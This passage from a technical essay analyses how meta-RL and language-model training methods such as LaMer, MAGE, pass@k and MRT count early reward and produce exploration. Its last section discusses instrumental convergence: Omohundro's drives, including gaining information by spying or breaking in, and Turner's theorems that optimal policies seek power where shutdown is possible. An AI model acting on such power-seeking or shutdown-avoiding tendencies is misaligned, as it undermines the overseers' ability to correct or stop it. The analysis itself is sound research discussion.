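With $n=30$ and the full memory, the bandit agent beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.614. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration requires repeated tasks and memory, but not always credit across episodes.

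Training on random actions also avoids the circle that Norman and Clune described, in which an agent stops exploring before it has learned to use what it finds. Random data contain pulls of every arm, whatever the agent has learned so far. However, none of the three arms has a known reward that the agent would have to give up to explore, so the bandit doesn't test whether an agent can be trained to accept the kind of loss that stopped RL² from exploring.

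### What total reward leaves undecided

Rentschler and Roberts say they assess whether agents forgo immediate reward to gather information that helps later. They measure total reward, on the grounds that agents that explore tend to find better strategies. But an agent can forgo immediate reward for information and still earn a low total, or earn a high total without making that trade.

An agent can explore and still score low. The random agent tries every arm and scores 0 by definition. An agent with a 32-token memory might also try every arm and then forget the results, so its score of −0.052 doesn't show whether it failed to explore. At $n=1$ the task ends after one pull, so no strategy can beat chance, and Thompson sampling also fell to about zero, at −0.066. The drop from 0.704 to 0.043 therefore shows that the agent had nothing to gain from exploring, but doesn't show how it would have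 behaved if exploring could have raised its score.

A high score doesn't require a sacrifice either. Suppose each arm's success rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. All three arms then look equally good at the start, so the first pull gives up nothing. If the arm fails, its expected rate drops to 1/3, compared with 1/2 for an untried arm, so even an agent that considers only the next pull switches. Trying another arm gives up expected reward only after a success, when the successful arm's expected rate is 2/3 and leaving it for an untried one gives up 1/6. A count of how often the agent left a successful arm for an untried one would be better evidence of a trade than its total reward.

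A map of ten trials in one gridworld shows where the agent spent its time. In the first three episodes, it spent 51% of its steps at its starting position, 9% in holes, and almost none at the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent 2.1% at the goal and 0.2% in holes. Its early reward was low, but it didn't yet know a route to the goal, so it had no good option to give up. Some of its steps also taught it little. Rentschler and Roberts report that in the worst trials the agent wasted time walking into walls.

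Exploring more clearly puts reward at risk once the agent knows a route. For example, if a ten-step route earns 0.1 and a five-step route earns 0.2, an agent that knows the longer route may fall into a hole and earn nothing while looking for the shorter one. In some trials, the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. It could have missed a worthwhile trade, or it could have been right to stop if the route was already short.

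Rentschler and Roberts also filled the agent's memory with experience from random actions before each test. They don't say whether this experience came from the task being tested. If it did, the agent started with information that it had given up nothing to get, and the reported scores leave out any reward lost in collecting it. If it came from other tasks, the agent first had to learn that its memories no longer applied. Either way, its first-episode score doesn't cleanly measure how it behaves when it knows nothing about a task.

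### How Thompson sampling explores

Without credit across episodes, the agent in the bandit task trained only to predict the immediate reward of each pull. Surprisingly, it performed about as well as it had with that credit. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to an approximate form of Thompson sampling.

An agent using Thompson sampling keeps a belief about how good each option is. In each round it draws one plausible value for every option from that belief, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates the belief with the result. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The agent has tried the first 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and the third only five times with two successes. A short-sighted agent keeps taking the first option. An agent using Thompson sampling takes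 the first 82% of the time and the third 18% of the time, because the third has an 18% chance of being the best. It almost never takes the second, which is very unlikely to be the best.

Each pull of the little-tried arm gives up almost 0.2 of expected immediate reward, though the information gained often makes up for the loss. But Thompson sampling doesn't calculate whether the information is worth the loss. It would still pull the little-tried arm 18% of the time if only one round remained, when information has no further use. In the maze, an agent using Thompson sampling that reached the last episode without having tried any goal would visit one 65.7% of the time, at an average loss of 0.4, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would visit none.

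Thompson sampling can also pass up information that it could get without giving up any reward. In another example from Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, one of $k$ ordinary actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the ordinary action that gives 1, so trying the extra action once reveals which one that is. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because it can never be the best one, and instead tries the ordinary actions one at a time.

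With ten ordinary actions, a guess earns 0.1 on average in the first round, while the extra action earns about 0.15. By guessing, Thompson sampling therefore gets less immediate reward and also learns less than it would from the extra action. Its scores are low at first and high once it finds the winning action, so they could easily be mistaken for the result of successfully trading early reward for information.

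### Was the agent using Thompson sampling?

A network trained to predict reward usually learns the average, whereas Thompson sampling needs a random draw. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a Transformer's estimates vary with the details of a long, chaotic history, almost as if it were drawing from a range of plausible rewards. Taking the action with the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. They call this "pseudo-Thompson Sampling" and acknowledge that they have no theory that establishes it.

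The evidence comes from running the agent many times in the same bandit, with a different random history in its memory each time. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more alike as it gained experience. That fits Thompson sampling, but it may also fit a simpler account, in which the agent always picks the arm with the best record. If the histories came from the bandit being tested, such an agent would start with different choices because the histories would favour different arms by luck. As results from the same bandit accumulated, more of its runs would settle on the same arm. Separating the two accounts would require knowing how much the agent's choices vary when the evidence about the arms stays the same.

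A good score doesn't require Thompson sampling, either. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared simple strategies on 64 five-armed bandits. A purely greedy strategy, which always picks the arm with the best average so far, earned 0.91 per pull over the first 50 pulls, while Thompson sampling, which explored more, earned 0.77. Over 300 pulls, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.01 for the greedy strategy and 1.00 for Thompson sampling. These averages don't show that the greedy strategy never pulled the best arm after round 50 in 25% of the bandits, which never happened with Thompson sampling.

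The gridworld results are better evidence that credit for later reward matters. Without that credit, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The agent still kept much of its advantage over random action, even though training gave it no reason to gather information for later episodes. The averages come from 100 test runs, but Rentschler and Roberts don't say how many agents they trained for each setting, so the gap might be smaller or larger with newly trained agents.

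### Discounting as a price

Discounting falls between giving reward full credit and giving it none. In a free episode, the agent loses no counted reward by exploring. A discount leaves the loss from exploring unchanged but reduces the value of the later reward that exploring makes possible.

In the maze, suppose that each episode counts $d$ times as much as the one before. The first visit to an unknown goal is then worth

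$$-0.4+0.3\,(d+d^2+d^3).$$

This is 0.5 without discounting and falls to zero when $d$ is about 0.65. When $d$ is lower than that, the best agent never visits a goal, although every reward nominally counts. A second visit after finding a trap is worthwhile only if $d$ is above about 0.76. When $d$ is between about 0.65 and 0.76, the best agent tries one goal and gives up if it is a trap.

Designers usually set the discount per step, which can hide how strong it is. A factor of 0.995, applied across a whole trial with 100 steps per episode, compounds to about 0.61 per episode, which is low enough to make staying away the best policy in the maze.

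The chance that a task will end works like a discount, because it lowers the expected value of later rewards. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, the task continued with probability $1-1/n$ after each episode, and the usual discount between episodes was 0.9. A reward one episode ahead therefore had an effective weight of $0.9\,(1-1/n)$, which is 0.87 for $n=30$ and 0.6 for $n=3$. Shortening the tasks also made it less worthwhile to give up immediate reward for later reward, so some of the fall in scores may come from agents that correctly explored less.

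Discounting may also matter for the agents that stood still in Norman and Clune's dark rooms. Norman and Clune don't apply a discount when they calculate the value of exploring there, and they don't give the rival agents' discount in their account of the training. The table shows the discount below which a first try is no longer worth making, based on the rewards in their rooms and nine steps per episode. This threshold holds if the discount applies across the whole trial and the agent always makes good use of what it finds.

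| Task | Lowest discount per step at which a first try pays |
|---|---|
| Dark room, $\rho=-4$ | about 0.97 |
| Dark room, $\rho=-2\sqrt2$ | about 0.93 |
| Bandit with a sure arm that pays 0.5 | about 0.71 |

With a discount of 0.99 per step, exploring would be worthwhile in all three tasks, and standing still would be a failure of training. With 0.95, standing still would be the best policy in the room with $\rho=-4$, so the agents there would have learned the right behaviour for their objective. But a discount of 0.95 would not explain the low scores in the room with milder traps, and it would not come close to explaining why RL² kept pulling the sure arm in the bandit. The bandit result is therefore still good evidence that training can remove worthwhile exploration, but how to interpret the result in the room with $\rho=-4$ depends on the discount, which readers need to check.

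An agent that trades reward for information should explore less as the discount gets stronger. For bandits with independent arms, the Gittins index gives the best policy under discounting, although it takes much more computation than Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling does not use the discount. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a slot machine with many arms until his friends arrive. If he expects fewer plays than there are arms, he should settle for the best of the few arms he has tried, but Thompson sampling would keep trying new ones.

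### Acting on a guess for a whole episode

PEARL, a meta-RL method from *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), applies the idea behind Thompson sampling to whole tasks. It summarises the task in a hidden variable $z$ and keeps a probability distribution over its values. In a new task, the agent draws a value of $z$, acts as if it were correct, and updates the distribution with the resulting experience. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the policy's weights stay fixed while the agent adapts to a task, so only the agent's information about the task changes.

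A robot chef using this method might guess that a household likes spicy food and cook a whole dinner on that assumption. If the guess is wrong, the dinner earns a low reward, but the robot learns something about the household. It chose the dinner because the food would be good if the guess were right, not because it wanted to learn.

An agent that acts on guesses can explore much faster if it keeps each guess for a whole episode. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues use a chain of states with a reward at one of its two ends, where the agent starts in the middle, $N$ steps from each end. If the agent draws a new guess at every step, it wanders back and forth and needs at least $2^N$ episodes on average to reach its first reward, which is 1,024 for $N=10$. If it draws one guess per episode, it walks straight to one end and knows after a single episode where the reward is. It persists only because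 it is following the best policy for its current guess, though this can look like planning to gather information.

An agent can even search systematically without receiving any reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that is given only a target state to reach. It isn't a meta-RL method, since it learns one environment at a time. The algorithm represents states as vectors and moves towards states whose vectors are similar to the goal's. At first, almost every state's vector is similar to the goal's. Training then makes the vectors of states on failed paths less similar, so the agent tries other places. Once it finds the goal, the vectors of states on the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent follows that path again.

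Bastankhah and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a simplified version without neural networks in a four-room maze and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The agent fails often at first and succeeds later, but it has no reward to give up during the early failures. It enters a room because the goal might be there, and it has no separate aim of finding out whether it is.

### Copying a learner

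Imitation can also produce exploration without trading reward for information. In Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, a Transformer trains on records of another RL algorithm learning many tasks, from its poor early episodes to its later successes. The Transformer learns to predict the algorithm's next action from the record so far. In a new task, it can then improve from episode to episode without any change to its weights.

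This kind of training teaches the copy to predict the original algorithm's actions accurately, regardless of how much reward they earn. If the original algorithm began with random moves, the best prediction is that early moves are random, so the copy may start badly too. If the original algorithm weighed reward against information, the copy may reproduce its choices without weighing the two itself. Early losses are therefore some evidence about the original algorithm, but little evidence of what the copy would do if getting information meant giving up more reward.

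Chen and colleagues trained language models to imitate the bandit strategy UCB. One version received a reward of 1 when it chose the arm UCB would have chosen and 0 otherwise. The bandit's payoffs didn't count toward this reward, and the model saw them only as a summary of past results. On the bandits it trained on, it still earned 1.05 per pull over 300 pulls, slightly more than UCB's 1.04.

The model explored differently from its teacher, UCB. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus grows slowly while the arm goes unpulled, so UCB eventually returns to every arm. In its written reasoning, the model usually described a formula in which the bonus depends only on how often it has pulled that arm. Under this formula, the bonus doesn't grow while an arm goes unpulled, so the model can abandon a good arm after a few unlucky pulls. The model never pulled the best arm after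 round 50 in 7.8% of the bandits, compared with 3.1% for UCB.

Chen and colleagues explain that UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average once it has enough data. A model that always picks that arm therefore matches UCB most of the time and earns most of the imitation reward. The model explored less than UCB even though its training didn't penalize it for low payoffs, so limited exploration doesn't show that training counted low payoffs against the model.

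## How is reward counted when language-model agents learn to explore?

A language-model agent often gets several tries at a task, or thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. As with the robot chef's first dinners, whoever trains the agent must decide whether a failed early try lowers its score. Papers on these agents rarely describe this as a choice of $K$, but their reward formulas contain one.

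### Several attempts with a discount between them

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train the language model Qwen3-4B on trials of up to three attempts, or episodes, at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. Its input for the next attempt includes the reflection and a record of the failed attempt, so it adapts without any change to its weights. The trial ends at the first success.

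The method is called LaMer. Let $r_n$ be the reward of attempt $n$ and $d$ the discount between attempts. Leaving aside a second discount within each attempt, the return that LaMer credits to an action in attempt $n$ is

$$G_n=r_n+d\,r_{n+1}+d^2r_{n+2}+\dots$$

Every attempt counts, so $K=0$, but later ones count for less. With the default $d=0.6$, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Unlike in the maze, the agent can't collect the same reward again, because a success ends the trial. What it learns in one attempt helps in the next only if the earlier attempt failed.

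The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. GiGPO, which trains on single attempts, is the strongest of the ordinary RL methods that Jiang and colleagues tested. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
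| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper, LaMer scores 7.9 points lower than GiGPO on the first attempt. On the second attempt, it solves 40% of the boards it failed on the first, compared with 6% for GiGPO. If a first-attempt success is worth 1 and that value is multiplied by $d = 0.6$ for each further attempt, LaMer scores 0.60 and GiGPO 0.54. LaMer would be ahead for any $d$ above about 0.36 in MineSweeper and about 0.33 in WebShop. Its low first-attempt scores are therefore consistent with a worthwhile trade of early reward for information.

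They may also come from less practice at first attempts. To give both methods the same number of attempts per update, Jiang and colleagues ran 24 separate first attempts at each task with GiGPO, and eight trials of up to three attempts with LaMer. LaMer therefore trained on only a third as many first attempts. The Sokoban results count somewhat against this explanation, since LaMer had the same disadvantage there and did no worse on the first attempt. Sokoban is also the only one of the three tasks in which the agent sees everything from the start, so the agent has the least to discover there.

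Varying the discount could separate the two explanations, because it would change the value of later success without changing the amount of practice. Jiang and colleagues did vary it, but they discuss its effect on success within three attempts. The best value was 0.6 in Sokoban and WebShop and 0.9 in MineSweeper. They also found that LaMer's attempts at a given task varied more than the ordinary RL agent's but less than the untrained model's. Variety alone is weak evidence of a trade, since an agent can vary its moves at random.

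A reflection earns no reward itself, and LaMer trains it on the reward of the next attempt. Agents that kept only their reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only the record of their moves. Training thus reinforces useful reflections for their later effects, but writing them doesn't require the agent to give up any reward in the game.

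### Rewarding improvement over the last attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, use the same model and also give it three attempts, but reward each attempt for its improvement over the one before. The reward for attempt $n$ is $r_n-r_{n-1}$, with $r_0=0$. This seems to make every attempt count. However, adding up the improvements from attempt $n$ to the last attempt, $N$, gives

$$(r_n-r_{n-1})+(r_{n+1}-r_n)+\dots+(r_N-r_{N-1})=r_N-r_{n-1}.$$

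The rewards of all the attempts in between cancel. When the agent acts in attempt $n$, the previous result $r_{n-1}$ is already fixed, so the agent's actions can affect only $r_N$. A poor first attempt earns less reward immediately, but later attempts can earn exactly that much more by improving on it. In a plain sum, MAGE is therefore final-episode meta-RL with $K=N-1$, like a version of E-RL² that counts only the last attempt's reward.

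A discount between attempts prevents the full cancellation. If each later improvement enters once, with weight $d$, $d^2$ and so on, the return becomes

$$G_n=-r_{n-1}+(1-d)\,r_n+d(1-d)\,r_{n+1}+\dots+d^{\,N-n}r_N.$$

The reward from every attempt except the last has a weight of $1-d$. Yang and colleagues use $d=0.6$, so losing a point in the first attempt lowers the return by 0.4.

Their printed formula is slightly different. To the improvement in attempt $n$, it adds the discounted *returns* of all later attempts, and each of those returns already includes the improvements that follow it. In a trial of three attempts, the last improvement therefore enters the first attempt's return twice, once through $G_2$ and once through $G_3$:

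$$G_1=r_1+d\,G_2+d^2G_3=(1-d)\,r_1+(d-2d^2)\,r_2+2d^2\,r_3.$$

The table compares the weights given to each result when counting reward for an action in the first attempt, with $d=0.6$ and no discount within attempts. The last column shows how many points the third attempt must gain to make up for losing one in the first, if the second stays the same.

| Return | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Gain needed |
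|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements, plain sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | Any |
| Improvements, each counted once | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| MAGE's printed formula | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| LaMer's formula | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.8 |

For actions in the first attempt, the repeated counting leaves the weight of the first attempt's reward unchanged, makes the second's slightly negative, and doubles the third's. If training follows the printed formula, an action in the first attempt therefore gets slightly less credit when it leads to a success in the second attempt but not in the third. For actions in the second attempt, the second attempt's reward has a positive weight of 0.4. This difference in sign suggests that the repeated counting was unintended.

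Yang and colleagues write that their objective gives the agent no incentive to maximise reward in the first two attempts, so its early scores may trail those of other methods. The claim about incentive is only roughly true with the discount they chose, because reward lost in the early attempts still counts at 40% of its normal weight.

In Sokoban, MAGE's success rate rose from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3% by the end of the trial, and in WebShop from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt. These rates count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they would rise even without learning. An agent with an independent 40.6% chance on every try would solve 79% of puzzles within three tries, though retrying helps less than that when puzzles differ in difficulty, as real ones do. GiGPO reached 71.9% under the same measure, so most of the final Sokoban score doesn't depend on MAGE's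 reward.

To test the effect of the reward, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a LaMer-style return and kept the rest of the method. Success in WebShop improved by only about 0.8 points over the trial. Even if counting early rewards in full suppresses exploration, it can't alone explain this small gain, because Jiang and colleagues' own LaMer agent improved by 21.3 points in WebShop with the same base model and the same discount. The two groups' set-ups differ in other ways. For example, only Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before each action.

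### The best of several separate attempts

Programmers who use a language model can ask for several answers and keep one that works. Pass@$k$ measures success in this situation. It is the expected reward of the best of $k$ answers:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1,\dots,r_k)\big].$$

If one answer is right, the wrong ones don't lower the score. This looks much like giving the agent episodes whose reward isn't counted, except that the agent samples the answers independently, so it can't use what it finds in one to improve another.

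Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, study this kind of objective under uncertainty about the rewards. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the expected best of $M$ actions drawn from it. In their simplest example, one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0. The first arm is the good one with probability 0.75. With a single draw, the best policy always picks the first arm. With two draws that would be wasteful, since a second pull of the same arm can't improve the result. If $p$ is the probability of picking the first arm, the score is

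$$0.75\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)+0.25\big(1-p^2\big),$$

which is highest at $p=0.75$. The policy then finds the good arm in 81% of cases, up from 75%. With three draws, the best $p$ falls to about 0.63.

An agent that made its two attempts in sequence and remembered the first could do better. It would pick the first arm, which looks best, and switch if it got nothing, so it would always find the good arm without giving up any expected reward on its first attempt. The ReMax policy picks the worse-looking arm a quarter of the time to cover both possibilities, which lowers its expected reward by an average of 0.125 per draw, and no later attempt learns from the result. If one parallel attempt read a sign that named the good arm, that would not help the others.

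ReMax takes more of these chances when the possible reward is larger. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 2 and another gives an uncertain reward that averages 1. With two draws, the best policy ignores the uncertain arm if its reward can be at most 2. If that arm gives 10 with probability 0.1, the best policy picks it about 31% of the time. A bonus for random-looking behaviour, the more usual way to encourage exploration, would treat both cases alike because the averages are the same.

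Nishimori and colleagues tested ReMax on bandits and video games, not on language models. In the games, a network estimated the value of each action, and training calculated the expected best of several draws from those estimates instead of letting the agent retry. In Craftax, a survival game, ReMax earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, compared with 9.31% for a similar method without an exploration bonus and 11.85% for one with a bonus. The researchers describe the behaviour in the games as closer to random variation than to planned information gathering.

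### What pass@k training does to failed answers

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) apply the best-of-$k$ objective to language models that solve puzzles and mathematics problems. They argue that ordinary training discourages exploration because an answer with a good idea but a wrong result gets no reward. The model then settles on safe answers and stops improving.

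In the basic version, the model writes a set of answers to a problem, and the procedure divides them into groups of $k$. Every answer in a group receives the group's best reward, so a wrong answer gets full credit if it shares a group with a right one. A later version averages over all possible groups. It gives each answer an advantage, which determines how much training raises the answer's probability, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. For 32 answers, this version's formula gives a wrong answer the following advantages.

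| Right answers out of 32 | Advantage of a wrong answer, $k=1$ | Advantage of a wrong answer, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| 8 | −0.58 | −0.22 |
| 16 | −1.00 | −0.23 |
| 24 | −1.73 | −0.13 |

Failures are penalized less with $k=4$, above all on problems that the model usually solves, but the advantages of right answers shrink by the same factor. In both cases, the advantages of all 32 answers must add up to zero, so the ratio between the advantages of a right and a wrong answer depends only on how many there are of each. Pass@$k$ training therefore reduces the weight of easy problems compared with hard ones, without changing the weight of failures relative to successes on the same problem.

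The objective is the chance of at least one success in $k$ answers, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ if the model solves a problem with probability $p$. This is still highest at $p=1$, but it flattens out as $p$ rises, so training stops pushing the model to become more certain about problems it already solves fairly often. Chen and colleagues found that training effort peaks on problems solved 25% of the time, instead of 50%. The objective can therefore keep the model's answers varied without rewarding it for gaining information.

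The model's wrong answers to maze problems became more diverse under pass@$k$ training, while their diversity stayed about the same under ordinary training. Randomly giving credit to 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers made the model worse, so rewarding wrong answers isn't enough by itself to improve it.

The table shows results on Enigmata, a set of puzzles, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Each cell gives the percentage of puzzles solved with one answer and then with $k$ answers.

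| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 |
| Single-answer | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 |
| Pass@$k$ | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Pass@$k$, then single-answer | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 |

The smaller model improved on both measures, so its greater variety did not reduce its single-answer accuracy. The larger model lost 0.7 points with one answer and gained 1.4 with several. Chen and colleagues conclude that exploring and exploiting can improve together. The smaller model's large improvement after a further round of single-answer training supports this, though the extra training may account for part of that gain.

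### Reasoning before a final answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before it answers. Ordinary training bases the reward only on the final answer, so the model can start on a wrong approach, drop it and try again without losing any reward, provided it finishes within the token limit. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) connect this explicitly to meta-RL in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They divide the reasoning into blocks and treat each block as an episode, so a reward for the final answer alone leaves all the earlier blocks unscored. They describe their own method as a balance between E-RL² and RL².

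Training on the final answer alone reinforces every block of reasoning that comes before a right answer, including blocks that contributed nothing. Qu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters and made it answer at once. Each new block tended to improve the answer when the reasoning had six to ten blocks, but when it had 41 to 45, accuracy often failed to rise and sometimes fell. Long reasoning probably goes with harder problems, which would explain some of the difference. But on these problems, stopping after fewer blocks and taking a majority vote among several answers worked better than reasoning for longer, so the model was wasting some of the search that training let it do without penalty.

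A length penalty directly subtracts reward for that search. In the simplest version, the model receives 1 for a right answer and loses $\lambda$ for each token. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, a 3,000-token check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than three percentage points. The penalty is the same whether or not the tokens are useful. MAGE also has a length penalty, but it starts only when a response exceeds half the maximum length.

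Qu and colleagues propose charging for slow progress instead. Let $J_j$ be the chance of a right answer if the model had to stop after block $j$. Measured against a solver that is always right, the regret over $k$ blocks is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-J_j).$$

For example, suppose a model starts with a 0.2 chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 after three successive blocks, the regret is 1.7. If it is 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the regret is 0.7. Final-answer reward would be the same on average for both lines of reasoning, because both end with a 0.9 chance.

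Training can't use this regret directly, because the best achievable $J_j$ for a given model is unknown. Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a bonus for progress, $J_j-J_{j-1}$, to the reward for the final answer. When this bonus is summed over a whole line of reasoning, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in MAGE's reward, and leave only the total progress, which is 0.7 in both examples above. The bonus distinguishes the examples only if each block gets credit for its own progress and none for later progress, as in Qu and colleagues' general formula. A block that immediately improves the model's best guess then gets a bonus, while one that only prepares for a later breakthrough is rewarded only through the final answer.

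One practical version interrupts the model's reasoning at a random point during training, has the model write some continuations that answer at once and others that keep thinking, and compares their scores. Another version keeps each successful line of reasoning only up to the block with the highest total progress. Because of the cancellation, this is the point where a forced answer is most likely to be right, so the model never learns to imitate the reasoning after it.

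Starting from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 54.5% on average across five mathematics benchmarks, the three kinds of reward gave these results:

| Training reward | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 55.0% | +0.5 |
| Final answer with a length penalty | 50.8% | −3.7 |
| Final answer with a progress bonus | 55.9% | +1.4 |

The length penalty reduced accuracy most on AIME 2025, a hard competition, from 36.7% to 30.3%. This fits the idea that penalizing every token discourages search where it is most needed, but the result comes from one penalty on one model, and a smaller penalty might have reduced accuracy less. The progress bonus shortened the reasoning slightly and improved accuracy, though accuracy was less than a point higher than with final-answer reward.

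### Do these papers measure reward given up early?

Most of the headline results concern final success, but each paper also contains some evidence about what happens earlier.

| Method | What counts in training | Evidence about early reward |
|---|---|---|
| LaMer | Every attempt until the first success, with a discount | Success on the first attempt |
| MAGE | Mostly the last attempt | Success after each attempt |
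| ReMax | The best of several draws | Cumulative regret in bandits |
| Pass@$k$ training | The best of several answers | Accuracy with one answer |
| MRT | The final answer, plus progress | Accuracy when forced to stop early |

Nishimori and colleagues come closest to counting all reward. They measured cumulative regret in bandits with ten arms and 1,000 rounds, and found that ReMax did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. Qu and colleagues also measured regret over the whole process, and MRT had the lowest regret of the methods they compared. However, they calculated regret from answers that the model gives only when researchers interrupt it. A low score on such an answer means that the model couldn't yet solve the problem, but the model loses no actual reward by thinking further.

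None of the five papers calculates how much reward the agent sacrifices to explore. LaMer's first attempts in MineSweeper would be a good place to try this. The visible numbers on a board determine how likely each hidden cell is to contain a mine, so researchers could count how often the agent passed over a safer cell for one that would reveal more information.

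## What would show that an agent gathers information as a means?

Counting the safer cells that LaMer passed over in MineSweeper would show how much reward it gave up for information, but not why it did so. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the reason, since it predicts that agents gather information as a means to their other goals.

### The argument for information

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues for the thesis with the example of a robot that values only winning chess games. More computing power would help it win, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both. He calls such subgoals drives, meaning tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. One is a drive to explore, because a system that finds resources early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them.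 He says systems will also want information itself, and may get it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. He treats both exploring and gathering information as part of acquiring resources. The abstract in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) likewise lists self-improvement, self-protection and resources, with no separate drive for information.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its general form in 2012. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them makes an agent's goal more likely to be realised for a wide range of final goals and situations. Information fits this description because an agent that learns something can still act as it would have acted without it. Learning therefore can't make its best decision worse in expectation, and it has positive value if some possible finding would lead to a better decision. This argument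 assumes that the agent doesn't prefer ignorance, that nobody else reacts to what it knows, and that getting the information takes no time or other resources. In practice, an agent may do better without information that takes too long to get.

The thesis therefore doesn't predict exploration everywhere. When every episode counts, visiting unknown goals in the original maze and avoiding them in the maze where traps take away 5 fit the thesis equally well.

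Convergence is also a claim about many goals, while a meta-RL experiment usually rewards one kind of thing. An agent that gained 1 from a trap in the maze and lost 1 from a treasure would also benefit from knowing which locations are traps and which are treasures. To test whether information is useful for different ends, an experiment would have to vary the reward like this while keeping the hidden facts the same.

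### What the power-seeking theorems cover

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R$ is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function $R$ can expect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction converts the result to reward per step. For example, if every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of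 the better of two rewards.

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the next rewards, and if those are independent draws from the same distribution, it has no tendency to keep options open or to close them.

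The theorems don't cover information gathering. In their model, the agent observes the full state, and the optimal policy is defined for known dynamics and rewards, so the agent has nothing left to find out. One could make the agent's belief part of the state, as in the Bayes-adaptive process described earlier. Information that the agent gets without giving up reward can't lower the best expected value for any reward function, so it can't lower the average over reward functions either. But whether giving up reward for information is optimal for most reward functions would depend on how much reward the agent gives up. The proof would also need its symmetries to hold among beliefs, which isn't guaranteed.

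Turner and colleagues also describe optimal policies and leave learned ones to future work. The RL² agents that kept pulling the sure arm show how much a learned policy can differ from an optimal one.

### Two claims about a means

An agent's exploration can be evidence for two different claims. The training claim is that training reinforced exploration because it raised later reward. The agent claim is that the agent represents information as a way to get later reward, and acts on that representation. A robot chef that searched the cupboards first in every training kitchen may have learned only to search first, in which case only the training claim is true. That chef would still search its current kitchen if it learned that it would move to another one tomorrow, where knowing these cupboards wouldn't help.

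Papers can treat evidence about an agent's reward as evidence about its aims. Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions "with the aim of acquiring information", which attributes an aim to the agent. But they measure total reward, which provides little evidence of the agent's aims.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide definitions that make the training claim more precise. They draw a decision problem as a graph in which arrows stand for causes, and an arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before it decides. An observation $X$ is material to a decision $D$ if the agent's best expected utility falls when the arrow between them disappears:

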